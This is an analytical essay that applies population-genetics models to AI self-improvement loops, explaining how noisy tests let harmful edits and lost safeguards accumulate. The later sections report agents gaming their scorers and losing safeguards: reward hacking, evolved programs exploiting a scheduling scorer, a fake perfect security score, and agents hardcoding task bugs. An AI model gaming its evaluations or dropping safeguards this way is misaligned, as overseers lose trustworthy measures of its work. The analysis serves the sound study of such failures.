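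## Mutation load: when harmful changes accumulate

Most keep rules let some harmful changes through, and later versions inherit them. Population geneticists measure the cost as genetic load. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* defines this as the reduction in a population's fitness compared with a population made up only of its fittest genotype. If w_max is the fitness of that genotype and w̄ the average fitness, the load is

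L = (w_max − w̄) / w_max.

Mutation load is the part of genetic load that harmful mutations cause. It can also be measured for a single lineage, using the best version in the lineage's history as the baseline instead of the fittest genotype. In the invented example with five proposals, the agent's true level was 53 tasks after the first kept change and 51 after the second, so its load is 2/53, or about 4%. This load doesn't appear in the log, because the recorded score rose from 52 to 55. Some geneticists measure load against the theoretical optimum instead. An error-free test would have taken the agent to 54 tasks, and against that level the load is about 6%, which includes the gain lost when the loop missed a helpful change.

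### Why the severity of each mutation cancels out

The classic result assumes a very large asexual population. Each individual inherits all of its single parent's mutations, much as a child in a loop inherits its parent's code, and acquires U new harmful mutations on average. If the number of new mutations follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events, a share e^(−U) of offspring acquire none. Each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s, and no mutation is helpful or reverses an earlier one.

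Let x₀ be the share of individuals without any harmful mutation, whose fitness is 1. They leave 1/w̄ times as many offspring as the average individual, and a share e^(−U) of those offspring are also free of harmful mutations. In the next generation, the share is therefore

x₀′ = x₀ · e^(−U) / w̄.

The population eventually reaches mutation–selection balance, where selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear. At that point x₀′ = x₀, which gives

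w̄ = e^(−U) and L = 1 − e^(−U).

The load does not depend on s, the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. With U = 0.5, average fitness settles at 61% of the maximum, a load of 39%, whether s is 1% or 10%. This is because selection takes longer to remove milder mutations, so more of them accumulate. At balance, the average individual carries U/s mutations, which is 5 when s is 10% and 50 when s is 1%.

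The same argument would apply to a loop that replaced all its versions every round with edited children and gave each parent offspring in proportion to its score. If 40% of the edits were harmful and none were helpful, the average score would settle at 60% of the best score, and making the harmful edits milder would not raise it. However, real loops usually keep the parent unchanged alongside the child, and they deliver the best version they have found rather than an average one. When the average version in an archive is worse than the best, the loop mainly wastes computing time by spending rounds on weaker parents.

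### Muller's ratchet

In a finite population, the class with the fewest harmful mutations can die out by chance. Hermann Muller described the consequence in 1964 in a passage that *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023) quotes: "an irreversible ratchet mechanism exists in the non-recombining species". Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, analyse the standard model, which John Haigh formulated in 1978. At mutation–selection balance, the number of harmful mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean U/s. In a population of N individuals, the expected size of the least-loaded class is therefore

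n₀ = N · e^(−U/s).

With N = 1000, U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the best class has 1000 × e^(−5), or about 7, individuals. Eventually, none of them leaves an offspring without a new mutation in some generation, and the class is lost permanently because mutations do not reverse in this model. The next-best class becomes the new best, which is one click of the ratchet, and is later lost in the same way.

In a very large population, the severity of mutations doesn't affect the load, but it strongly affects the ratchet. If each mutation reduced fitness by 50%, the least-loaded class would have 368 members. At 5%, the formula gives fewer than one, so the ratchet would turn very quickly and these milder mutations would accumulate.

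No exact formula for the speed of the ratchet is known, and *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) still uses approximations. Etheridge and colleagues' rule of thumb is that clicks are common if γ = U / (s · ln(NU)) is between 0.5 and 1 and extremely rare if it is below 0.5. In the example, γ is 0.80 and would fall below 0.5 only if the population exceeded about 44,000. Population size also mattered in the simulations in *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects in hybridogenetic populations*, where harmful mutations often spread to every member in populations of 200 but only occasionally in populations of 2,000.

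The ratchet turns only if a population loses its best version and cannot get it back. An archive prevents this for any property that the loop measures accurately. In a circle-packing search, for example, the score is exact, so the best program stays at the top of the database no matter how many of its descendants are worse. Later rounds can start from that program again unless the loop deletes it.

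A noisy score weakens the archive's protection. In the example with five proposals, the archive would record a score of 52 for the better agent (true level 53) and 55 for the worse one (true level 51). A loop that returned to the agent with the highest recorded score would therefore choose the worse one. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each task, as in that example, the loop would need about 5,000 task runs per agent for the true two-point difference to be twice the standard error of the measured difference.

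A single-incumbent loop is a population of one, so each harmful change it keeps by mistake replaces a better version, which is equivalent to one click of Muller's ratchet. The earlier version usually survives in the file history, but nothing triggers a return to it, because the log records the harmful change as an improvement.

Archiving earlier agents does not protect a property that nobody records. For example, an archive may contain an early agent that told users which checks it had skipped, and later agents that do not. If the loop ranks agents only by tasks solved, reporting skipped checks gives the early agent no advantage, and the loop can abandon its branch without any sign of a loss.

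### What happens when models learn from earlier models

A closer analogue of Muller's ratchet appears when each model learns from the previous model's output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats a model's knowledge as a set of items with different frequencies. Each child model learns from a finite number of samples of its parent's output. Any item missing from those samples disappears from the lineage, just as a rare gene variant can vanish from a small population. Gilestro reproduces this irreversible loss in simulation but does not model the harmful mutations that drive Muller's ratchet.

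Fresh data from outside can replace what the lineage has lost. If each generation also receives m verified real samples, and m is much smaller than n, the lineage keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%, regardless of n. Keeping rare items takes more real samples. An item with frequency p appears in the real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp), so an item that occurs once in 10,000 samples has about a 63% chance of appearing when a generation receives 10,000 real samples.

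The same calculation applies to a loop's test items. If 1% of tasks require a certain behaviour, a random test of 16 items has a 15% chance of including any of them. A test of 256 items has a 92% chance, but it will contain only two or three such tasks on average. A loop that uses the smaller test will usually fail to detect a change that destroys the behaviour.

### The error threshold

A population can also lose its best genotype without the chance events that drive Muller's ratchet. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described an error threshold. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) explains it as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. Beyond the threshold, mutation destroys copies of the best genotype faster than selection can replace them. This happens even in an infinite population, where the ratchet does not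 operate.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the idea to two genotypes. Genotype 1 has fitness w₁, and a share μ₁ of its offspring mutate into genotype 2. Genotype 2 has the lower fitness w₂, and a share μ₂ of its offspring mutate and die. Genotype 1 persists only if

w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

In one example, genotypes 1 and 2 have fitnesses of 3 and 2, and genotype 1 mutates twice as often. The threshold comes when half of genotype 1's offspring and a quarter of genotype 2's mutate, because each then leaves 1.5 unmutated offspring. At higher mutation rates, the less fit genotype takes over because fewer of its offspring mutate. The population dies out only if even the best genotype cannot replace itself.

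The threshold has no direct counterpart in most loops because a stored program, unlike a genotype, doesn't need to be copied accurately to survive. A loop can make a thousand bad edits to copies of its best program and still have the original. The exception is a loop that always discards the parent. DGM's run without an archive did this, so it had no protection against losing a good version.

Biologists disagree about how lethal mutations affect the error threshold. Wilke argues, citing a mathematical proof by others, that a threshold exists only if no genotype is lethal, because dead mutants cannot compete with the best genotype. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this and finds that high lethality can even create a threshold. In a self-improvement loop, a non-viable change is the counterpart of a lethal mutation. DGM never stores the children of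 such changes, so these changes use computing time but add nothing to the load.

### Changes too small for selection to detect

Some harmful changes survive because their effects are too small for selection to act on. Tomoko Ohta made this the basis of the nearly neutral theory in 1973. In a population of N individuals in which each carries one copy of its genes, a new mutation that lowers fitness by s has a probability of about

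P = (e^(2s) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

of eventually spreading to every member. For a mutation without any effect, the probability is 1/N. In a population of 1,000, a mutation that costs 0.01% spreads 90% as often as a neutral one, and a mutation that costs 0.1% spreads 31% as often. At a cost of 1%, it practically never spreads. The boundary lies at a cost of roughly 1/N.

Test noise has a similar effect in a loop, and the size of that effect depends on the number of test items. Under the bell-curve model of noise with v = 0.1, a change that lowers the true score by 2 points passes a fresh 16-item test 80% as often as a neutral change, but passes a 256-item test only 31% as often. A 2-point loss is therefore almost neutral in a loop that selects on 16 items. Doubling a population halves the smallest effect that selection can act on, but a loop needs four times as many test items to halve it.

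A related idea, the drift barrier, is that selection can lower the mutation rate only so far. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour organisms that copy their genes more accurately. But as accuracy improves, each further gain brings a smaller benefit, until it is too small for selection to act on. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* traces this argument to Ohta's theory. The drift barrier predicts lower mutation rates in larger populations, and *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that rates across all life vary a thousandfold and fall as effective population size rises. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* (2026), it is less clear whether the theory explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates.

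Agents that edit themselves could meet the same barrier, because they pass on their tendency to make harmful edits. Suppose a change to an agent's editing tool makes 5 more out of every 100 later edits harmful, and each of these lowers the score by 2 points. The expected loss is at most 0.1 points per round, which is too small for any practical benchmark to detect. A change that makes many children crash is much easier to detect. This difference may be one reason the share of working children rose in DGM's main run while the value of the edits did not.

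Hu and Tang use the drift barrier as an analogy for a limit on performance. As a version improves, its proposals may become more harmful on average or differ less from one another. Eventually the test can no longer pick out the few good ones. For example, suppose that proposals lower the score by 7.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the loop tests four per round:

- With 16 items, the best threshold is a measured gain of 28 points. A candidate reaches it about once in 30,000 attempts, so progress practically stops.
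- With 256 items, the best threshold is 1.8 points. The loop keeps a change in about 9% of rounds and gains a little over 2 points in 20 rounds.

The proposals are equally good in both cases. Hu and Tang caution that this is a local guide, not an upper limit, because the quality and variety of proposals change as the loop moves to new versions.

### A steady decline that looks like progress

The worst case in Hu and Tang's model is a loop in which every proposal is slightly harmful by the same amount. The test has no good candidates to find, so noise alone decides which changes the loop keeps. If each proposal has the true effect μ, which is below zero, and the loop keeps a change in a share p of rounds, the true score changes by

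μ · p per round.

The decline continues at this rate as long as the loop draws fresh test items and the proposals stay the same. Under keep-if-better, the loop keeps only changes with a positive measured gain.

The table continues the example of a change that lowers the true score by 2 points, assuming v = 0.1, fresh test items in every round and independent noise for each candidate.

| Candidates per round | Test items | Rounds that keep a change | Average measured gain of a kept change | True change after 10 rounds |
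|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40% | +5.6 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 87% | +7.4 | −17.4 |
| 16 | 16 | almost 100% | +12.0 | −20.0 |
| 1 | 256 | 16% | +1.0 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 256 | 49% | +1.2 | −9.8 |
| 16 | 256 | 93% | +1.6 | −18.7 |

With four candidates and 16 test items, the measured gains add up to about 65 points over ten rounds, while the true score falls by 17 points. Comparing more candidates speeds up the decline. Adding test items slows it but does not stop it, so the only good decision here is to keep none of the changes.

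The figures for several candidates are somewhat too high because they assume independent noise. If the candidates share half of the noise variance, roughly as they did in Hu and Tang's experiments, the loop with four candidates keeps a change in about 71% of rounds with 16 items and 37% with 256.

Real loops also receive some helpful proposals. Suppose a loop tests one candidate per round and each change either raises or lowers the true score by 2 points. With 16 test items, the loop keeps 60% of the helpful changes and 40% of the harmful ones, so it declines if fewer than 40% of proposals are helpful. With 256 items, this break-even share falls to 16%. In Hu and Tang's detailed runs, the helpful share after the first rewrite ranged from 4% to 39%, always below the 40% threshold and sometimes below 16%. In practice, effect size also matters, because a few large improvements can outweigh many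 small losses.

### Reused test items slow the decline

Most loops reuse the same test items, which can cause lock-in because later candidates have to beat an inflated score. If the measurement errors of different versions were independent, the incumbent would hold the highest score measured so far. The best of four new candidates in round t would then beat it with a probability of at most 4/(4t + 1). Over 20 rounds, the loop would keep about three changes, compared with 17 when the items are fresh. Actual candidates can benefit from some of the same errors as the incumbent, so reusing items may protect less against harmful changes than these figures suggest.

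Hu and Tang found signs of the effect in their main runs. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes that the loops kept in the first round exceeded the true gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the fresh-item model predicts. For later changes that replaced an already selected version, the gap was 5.2 points, although the model predicts 9.7. A new version's gain is less exaggerated when the version it replaces already has an inflated score.

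Evidence of a real decline is limited. In early runs on the bank-message task, Hu and Tang's loops lost accuracy while their own scores rose, but there were only three runs and the loss could have been due to chance. Only four of the eight runs in the main study lost accuracy, although ZayxShawn's smallest model also declined under keep-if-better. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of stagnation hidden by rising scores than of continuous decline. But reusing the test items does not similarly protect a property outside the score, because an inflated score does not measure that property.

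### Proposals are informed

The most obvious objection to the analogy is that a language model reads the code and the failures rather than editing at random, so harmful mutations in an organism may be a poor guide to the model's mistakes. The basic form of Muller's ratchet also includes no helpful mutations, while the best model in the cosmology experiments improved its parent program in about a third of its proposals.

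*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how much difference informed changes could make by comparing three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection changes the population. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Agent-directed evolution adds a step in which individuals generate several variants of themselves and an evaluator picks the best before further learning.

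Lo and Zhao measure adaptation by growth regret, the growth a population loses because its behaviour is not optimal. In their main example, one individual in 10,000 starts with the best behaviour for the new environment. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret. Inherited learning cuts this to 22 generations, and agent-directed search cuts it to 6.2 with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

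These results assume that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target and that only the size of the step is uncertain, which removes mutation load from the model. Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation. In measured loops, many changes go the wrong way. Most of Hu and Tang's later rewrites were harmful, and He found that DGM's edits repaired the failures that had prompted them no more often than chance. Informed proposals differ from random edits in the average and spread of their effects, but a loop still accumulates load if the average is bad enough and the test is noisy. Informed proposals can also share a fault, whereas the effects of random edits on an unmeasured property are more likely to cancel out.

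### Versions can return, but edits interact

Unlike dead ancestors, old versions of software can be restored, and developers do so routinely. Deleted code can also reappear without anyone deliberately restoring it, as often happened in the EvoTrace runs. Biologists call the equivalent a back mutation, and their models usually treat it as rare or leave it out. Such reversals weaken the ratchet but do not stop it alone, because a loop can bring back a harmful line as easily as a useful one.

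Gilestro tested the value of stored ancestors in an experiment with trained models. Three lineages started from the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Some lineages also merged with another model in each generation by averaging the weights they had trained:

| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
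| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if no worse than the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current model from another lineage | 0.27 |

Merging with a stored ancestor worked much better than merging with a current model, which fits the idea that old versions preserve something useful. But lineages that never merged did better still, so merging with an old version is not a remedy if the loop has to do it whether or not it helps. Letting lineages refuse a merge avoided the collapse. This worked because Gilestro had a validation score for the relevant skills.

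Undoing one old change is harder than restoring a whole version, because edits interact. If a loop keeps a harmful change and later edits come to rely on it, removing the change can break code that now works. Going back to the version before the mistake would lose every helpful edit made since. Geneticists call this kind of dependence between changes epistasis. *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination* explains that epistasis does not alter the average fitness of an asexual population, provided that fitness falls towards zero as harmful mutations accumulate. This is because the derivation above uses only the class without harmful mutations. In software, fitness may not fall towards zero, since a program with many small faults can still pass most tests.

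Interactions can also reduce the load, because a later edit may compensate for an earlier mistake. Adding up the harm of each change separately could therefore overstate the total. In sexual species, offspring can inherit good genes from both parents without some of the harmful ones, which slows the ratchet. Loops such as ELITE similarly combine separate improvements in one child. But parts that work well separately may fail together, and Gilestro notes that nobody can yet measure how strongly two real skills depend on each other.

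### People choose what selection acts on

The analogy with biology is weakest on the point most important for honesty and safety. Selection in biology acts against every harmful mutation unless its effect is too small, but a change in a loop can be very harmful to users without affecting the score. Adding more candidates or test items would not expose such a change to selection. Gilestro calls the fitness function the open problem for populations of models, because whoever runs the population writes the criterion. In one of the simulations, agents that scored each other only on agreement converged on a wrong answer.

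Lo and Zhao reach a related conclusion about an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time, but agents start at 40% and the evaluator rewards them for approaching 55%. By their formulas, the agents remove 94% of their growth regret and then stop improving, although their measured performance keeps rising. Testing more variants only gets them to 55% sooner.

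In this model, the population eventually recovers because a separate lineage that already behaves optimally has more offspring and takes over. With these numbers, the recovery is about 80 times slower than the agents' own adaptation. It also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour is still reproducing and that selection acts on real outcomes as well as on the evaluator's score. A self-improvement loop normally meets neither condition.

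## How properties outside the score change

When a loop raises an agent's score, the agent may also become more or less honest or cautious, even though neither quality counted in any keep decision. Such a change can come from drift, proposal bias, hitchhiking or correlated response, and whether a stricter keep rule would help depends on the cause. For the same gain in score, stricter selection reduces drift and usually limits proposal bias and hitchhiking, but under the simplest assumptions it does not affect a correlated response.

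### Four ways to lose a safeguard

Suppose a coding agent's instructions require it to ask the user before deleting files. The score is the share of coding tasks the agent solves, so asking does not raise the score. After 200 rounds, the agent deletes files without asking.

Drift could have weakened the rule about deleting files. One proposal reworded "ask before deleting files" as "take care when deleting files". The change made no difference to the true score, but the loop kept it after a test run scored high by chance. Another run of the loop could just as easily have kept a rewording that made the rule stricter.

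Under proposal bias, the language model that writes the proposals tends to shorten instructions and often cuts lines unrelated to solving tasks. Most proposals then weaken the rule, including those the loop rejects.

Hitchhiking requires two edits in one proposal. Suppose the model adds a faster code-search tool and leaves out the rule about deleting while rewriting the same file. The tool raises the score, so the loop keeps both edits. In sexual species, recombination gradually separates genes that started out together, so the correlations this association causes decay over time (Walsh 2018, *Selection on Multiple Traits*). Most loops never recombine versions, so the new tool and the missing rule stay together until a later edit happens to restore the rule.

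A single edit can cause a correlated response. Nobody answers the agent's questions during the test, so an agent that waits for an answer sometimes exceeds the time limit. Deleting the rule that makes it ask and wait removes a safeguard and raises the score, because the agent finishes more tasks. Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects two traits.

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
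|---|---|
| Drift | Repeated runs from the same start end up on both sides of the starting level |
| Proposal bias | Rejected proposals weaken the rule too, and so does a run that keeps changes at random |
| Hitchhiking | Putting the rule back leaves the score gain intact |
| Correlated response | Putting the rule back costs some of the score gain |

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can start by measuring the property on rejected proposals as well as kept ones, because

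average effect of kept changes = average effect of all proposals + difference due to selection.

Suppose the average proposal lowers the share of deletions that the agent confirms by 0.5 percentage points, and the average kept change lowers it by 1.5. Proposal bias then accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the drop per kept change. The remaining 1 percentage point comes from a correlated response, from harmful edits that tend to arrive with helpful ones, or from chance.

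A control run removes selection by keeping the same share of proposals at random. Across several control runs, bias shifts the average and drift spreads the results apart. Biologists use the same design. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes an experiment by Wilkinson on stalk-eyed flies. For ten generations, Wilkinson bred from the males with the longest eye stalks for their body size in two populations and from those with the shortest in two others, and kept two more as controls. He picked the females at random. After the ten generations, the ratio of eye stalk to body length averaged 1.29 in males from the long-stalk lines and 1.14 in males from the short-stalk lines. In females, it averaged 0.90 and 0.82. Drift would be unlikely to move the females in the same direction as the males in every selected line.

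A researcher can distinguish hitchhiking from a correlated response by restoring the lost rule and testing the agent again. The test must be large if the rule lowers the score only slightly. With the noise level from earlier examples (v = 0.1), a 2-point difference in score reaches twice its standard error only with about 1,000 test items.

### What a language model's edits do without selection

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reports what are in effect control runs. A language model changed a short program over 300 steps, each time starting from the previous version. The prompt contained no score or goal, and the chain accepted every valid program. The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with commands such as IF, WHILE and TURN_LEFT.

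The researchers counted how many different programs each chain visited. They also counted "skeletons", which record a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. For comparison, they made random edits to the same starting programs, replacing one part at a time.

| Source of edits | Different programs in 300 steps | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | about 270 | about 143 |
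| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The table shows averages over 30 chains for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had picked these four requests from a set of 50, and they tried each of the 50 on three starting programs. In 87% of those 150 chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93% of its edits returned to a skeleton it had already visited. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

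Other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. These comparisons rest on one chain per model and request. Requests that seemed similar in meaning also gave very different results, so the wording of a loop's prompt can change its proposal bias in ways its designer would not expect.

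Random edits kept finding new structures under the same rules, so the narrowing must come from the language model. The result is weaker evidence that the model pushes programs in a consistent direction. Gurkan and colleagues counted repeats only within each chain, so separate chains may end up with different programs. They examined only structure, in one small language, and two programs with the same skeleton might behave differently. A real loop also gives the model scores and failures, which could push it out of a narrow region. Still, some lines recurred in the EvoTrace runs, so some repetition survives selection.

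Proposal bias may not keep accumulating if edits tend to return to forms the model usually produces. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models repeatedly rewrote text, and properties such as toxicity and positivity settled towards equilibrium values. An agent's instructions might likewise lose a safeguard within the first 50 rounds and change little afterwards, or gain one that the model usually includes.

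### The formula for a correlated response

In animal breeding, artificial selection on one trait almost always changes others, according to *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* (Bohren, Hill and Robertson, 1966).

The geneticist Russell Lande's equation, R = Gβ, predicts the response of several traits together. For two traits, x and y, it becomes

R_x = V_x·β_x + C·β_y

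R_y = V_y·β_y + C·β_x.

V_x and V_y are the variances of the heritable effects on each trait, and C is the covariance of those effects, which is positive if effects that raise one trait tend to raise the other. β is the selection gradient, or how much fitness changes with one trait while the other stays constant. If selection does not act directly on y, β_y is zero, but y still changes by C·β_x.

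A trait can even change in the opposite direction to the direct selection on it. In a LibreTexts example, 634 Galápagos finches were measured in 1976, and 15% survived to the following year. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, a longer bill was a slight disadvantage (β = −0.144). Average bill length still rose from 10.63 in 1976 to 10.95 in the next generation, because heavier birds with deeper bills survived better and the genes for those traits also lengthened the bill.

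Breeders often use a version of the formula that shows how strict the selection is. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits*, a study of beef cattle, takes it from a textbook by Douglas Falconer and Trudy Mackay. Per generation, it is

CR_y = i · h_x · r · σ_y.

| Term | Meaning for a breeder | Counterpart in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| CR_y | change in trait y from selecting on trait x | average effect of a kept change on the unselected property |
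| i | selection intensity: how far the selected parents exceed the average, in standard deviations of the measured trait | how far the kept proposals exceed the average proposal in measured score |
| h_x | accuracy: the square root of x's heritability | correlation between measured and true effects on the score |
| r | genetic correlation between x and y | correlation, over all proposals, between true effects on the score and on the property |
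| σ_y | standard deviation of heritable values of y | how much proposals differ in their true effects on the property |

The direct response in x is R_x = i · h_x · σ_x. Dividing one formula by the other gives

CR_y / R_x = r · σ_y / σ_x.

Both i and h_x cancel, so the loss per unit of true gain depends on what the proposals are like, and neither a stricter threshold nor a more accurate score changes it. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses a simpler form of the same rule, in which the correlated response equals the direct response times the genetic correlation, with each trait in units of its own standard deviation.

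The value of r must come from true effects. Luck can make two measurements agree or disagree when they come from the same test run, for example because the agent happened to take an easy path that improved both. In Walsh's notation, the measured correlation is

r_P = r·h_x·h_y + r_E·√((1 − h_x²)(1 − h_y²)),

where r_E is the correlation between the errors. If h_x² and h_y² are both 0.5, r is −0.1 and r_E is +0.3, the measured correlation is −0.05 + 0.15 = +0.10. The property would appear to improve with the score although selection makes it worse. Measuring the two in separate runs removes the shared luck. Even with error-free measurements, a researcher needs about 400 proposals for a correlation of −0.1 to be twice its standard error.

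### An illustration with 1,000 proposals

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a real loop. Suppose the effects of proposals on the score and on honesty follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, with a correlation of −0.1 between them. Suppose also that the score has no error and that the effects of kept changes add up. A breeder gets the average of the selected parents, but a single lineage accumulates every kept change, so its total change in score or honesty is the average effect of the kept changes multiplied by their number.

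Selection intensity is 0.966 when the top 40% of changes are kept and 2.27 when only the top 3% are. At 40%, the 400 kept changes raise the score by 400 × 0.966 = 386 units and lower honesty by a tenth as much, or 38.6. The changes also have effects on honesty that are unrelated to the score. These partly cancel, and they give the total change in honesty a standard deviation of √400 = 20 units across repeated runs.

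The last row of the table adds a proposal bias, assuming that the average proposal lowers honesty by 0.05 units.

| | Top 40% of 1,000 | Top 3% of 1,000 | Top 3% of about 5,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes kept | 400 | 30 | 170 |
| Gain in score | 386 | 68 | 386 |
| Correlated loss of honesty | 38.6 | 6.8 | 38.6 |
| Random spread (drift) | 20 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Extra loss from proposal bias | 20 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

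With the same 1,000 proposals, the strict rule looks much safer but achieves less than a fifth of the gain. At equal gain (last column), it needs 170 kept changes instead of 400, which cuts drift by about a third and the loss from proposal bias by more than half but leaves the correlated loss the same.

Less drift also makes the loss more certain. Ignoring proposal bias, about 3% of runs with the looser rule would end with honesty no worse than at the start, because chance offset the correlated loss. With the strict rule, fewer than 0.2% would.

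A more accurate score has similar benefits and the same limit. In the later rounds of Hu and Tang's pilot, a 16-item test would have had an accuracy (h_x) of about 0.67. At that accuracy, the looser rule would need about 600 kept changes to gain 386 units. Drift would rise to 24, and the correlated loss would still be 38.6.

Whether the gain in score is worth the loss of honesty depends on how much people value honesty compared with the score. If one unit of honesty is worth ten units of score, the loss exactly cancels the gain, however strict the rule is. If honesty is worth more than that, the loop does net harm from the first change it keeps.

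### The argument that stricter selection protects values

The case for strictness has four premises:

1. A kept change can alter an unselected property for reasons unrelated to the score.
2. To reach a given score, a stricter rule keeps fewer changes.
3. Fewer kept changes bring less drift, fewer hitchhiking edits and a smaller total effect of proposal bias.
4. Changes that raise the score have no general tendency to harm the property.

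It follows that a strict loop reaches the same score with its honesty or caution closer to the starting level.

The first premise has good support, since many of Schulte and colleagues' neutral edits changed how a program worked without affecting its test results.

The second holds in the illustration, but only because the strict loop can examine 5,700 proposals instead of 1,000. It also depends on comparing loops at the same score. In loops that run for a fixed number of rounds, as many do, comparing more candidates per round increases the number of changes kept.

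Bundled edits weaken the third premise. Suppose half of all proposals contain one edit and half contain four, and each edit independently changes the score by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation one. Bundles have more variable total effects, so they make up 98% of the proposals that gain more than 3 units, but only half of those that gain more than zero. To gain 386 units, a loop with a threshold of zero keeps about 320 changes containing about 800 edits, while a loop with a threshold of 3 keeps 100 changes containing about 390 edits. The higher threshold reduces the number of changes by more than two-thirds, but only halves the number of edits that could carry a hitchhiker.

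Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, that r is zero or positive. This premise can be true. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking, meaning gains on a visible test that do not reflect real improvement, fell from 55% to 32% over a run of AIDE². The loop's hidden evaluations may have linked honest work to high grades.

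### The argument that stricter selection favours gaming

The opposing argument concerns exploits, meaning changes that raise the score through a fault in the test:

1. Some proposals are exploits, and keeping them makes the system less trustworthy.
2. Exploits make up a larger share of the top-scoring proposals than of the moderately good ones.
3. A stricter rule takes more of its changes from the top.

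If all three are true, a strict loop owes more of its score to exploits than a lenient one.

The conclusion depends on the second premise. If a share π of proposals are exploits, and E(t) and H(t) are the probabilities that an exploit and an honest change score above a threshold t, then the share of exploits among the kept changes is

π·E(t) / [π·E(t) + (1 − π)·H(t)].

This share rises with the threshold only if E(t)/H(t) rises, so exploits must become more common relative to honest changes as gains increase. In the next table, 1% of proposals are exploits, and honest changes have a mean gain of zero and a standard deviation of one.

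| Gain from an exploit | Exploits among the top 40% | Exploits among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an honest change | 1% | 1% |
| Small but reliable (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.25) | 2% | practically none |
| Large (mean 2, standard deviation 1) | 2.4% | 17% |

A strict selection rule filters out small exploits, such as choosing a lucky random seed, because they raise the score less than the best honest changes do. It keeps large exploits because they raise the score more.

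When exploits are large, whether the strict rule keeps more of them than the looser one depends on when the loop stops. Out of 1,000 proposals, the looser rule keeps the top 40%, which contain about ten exploits, and the strict rule keeps the top 3%, which contain about five. If both loops instead run until they reach the same measured gain of about 400 units, the strict loop examines about 5,500 proposals and keeps roughly 29 exploits, compared with ten for the looser one. Strictness is therefore riskier in a loop that stops at a target score than in one that stops after a fixed number of proposals.

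This differs from the earlier illustration, where the correlated loss was the same at equal gain. With a single correlation, the relationship between score and honesty is the same at every score, whereas large exploits concentrate the harm among the highest scores.

### Exploits among the highest scores

In some loops, many of the highest-scoring candidates exploit the scorer. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-examined 600 code-search runs on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best program scored about five times as high as the baseline, but it scheduled only three of the transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached that score. A rule that kept only the very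 best programs from that run would have kept only programs that used the exploit.

In the same study, the second premise fails for some tasks and search methods. On the transaction task, another search method, EvoX, ran 40 times, and every winning program scheduled all the transactions. In circle packing and another geometry problem, the scorer checks that the output is valid, which prevents this kind of shortcut.

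Exploits can raise a score far more than ordinary improvements do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an edit with no meaningful content raised one measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a language model asked to balance the load among an AI model's "experts", or specialised parts, achieved a high score by giving zero weight to 97% of them. The same paper found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made small edits. Large rewrites therefore increase the risk of gaming as well as hitchhiking.

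*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. The share π in the formula then rises from round to round because later proposals inherit the exploit from their parents. Some of the 69 programs may have inherited their exploit this way, so their number may overstate how often the language model found it independently.

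A safety measure added to the score is still subject to this problem. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports an evolved agent that appeared to complete all 30 security tasks used in the search and block every attack, but this perfect score was an artefact. The original agent had a combined score of 46.7%. In other runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced agents with the typical bugs of those tasks written into their code, including one that treated every task as the same kind of memory error.

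### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

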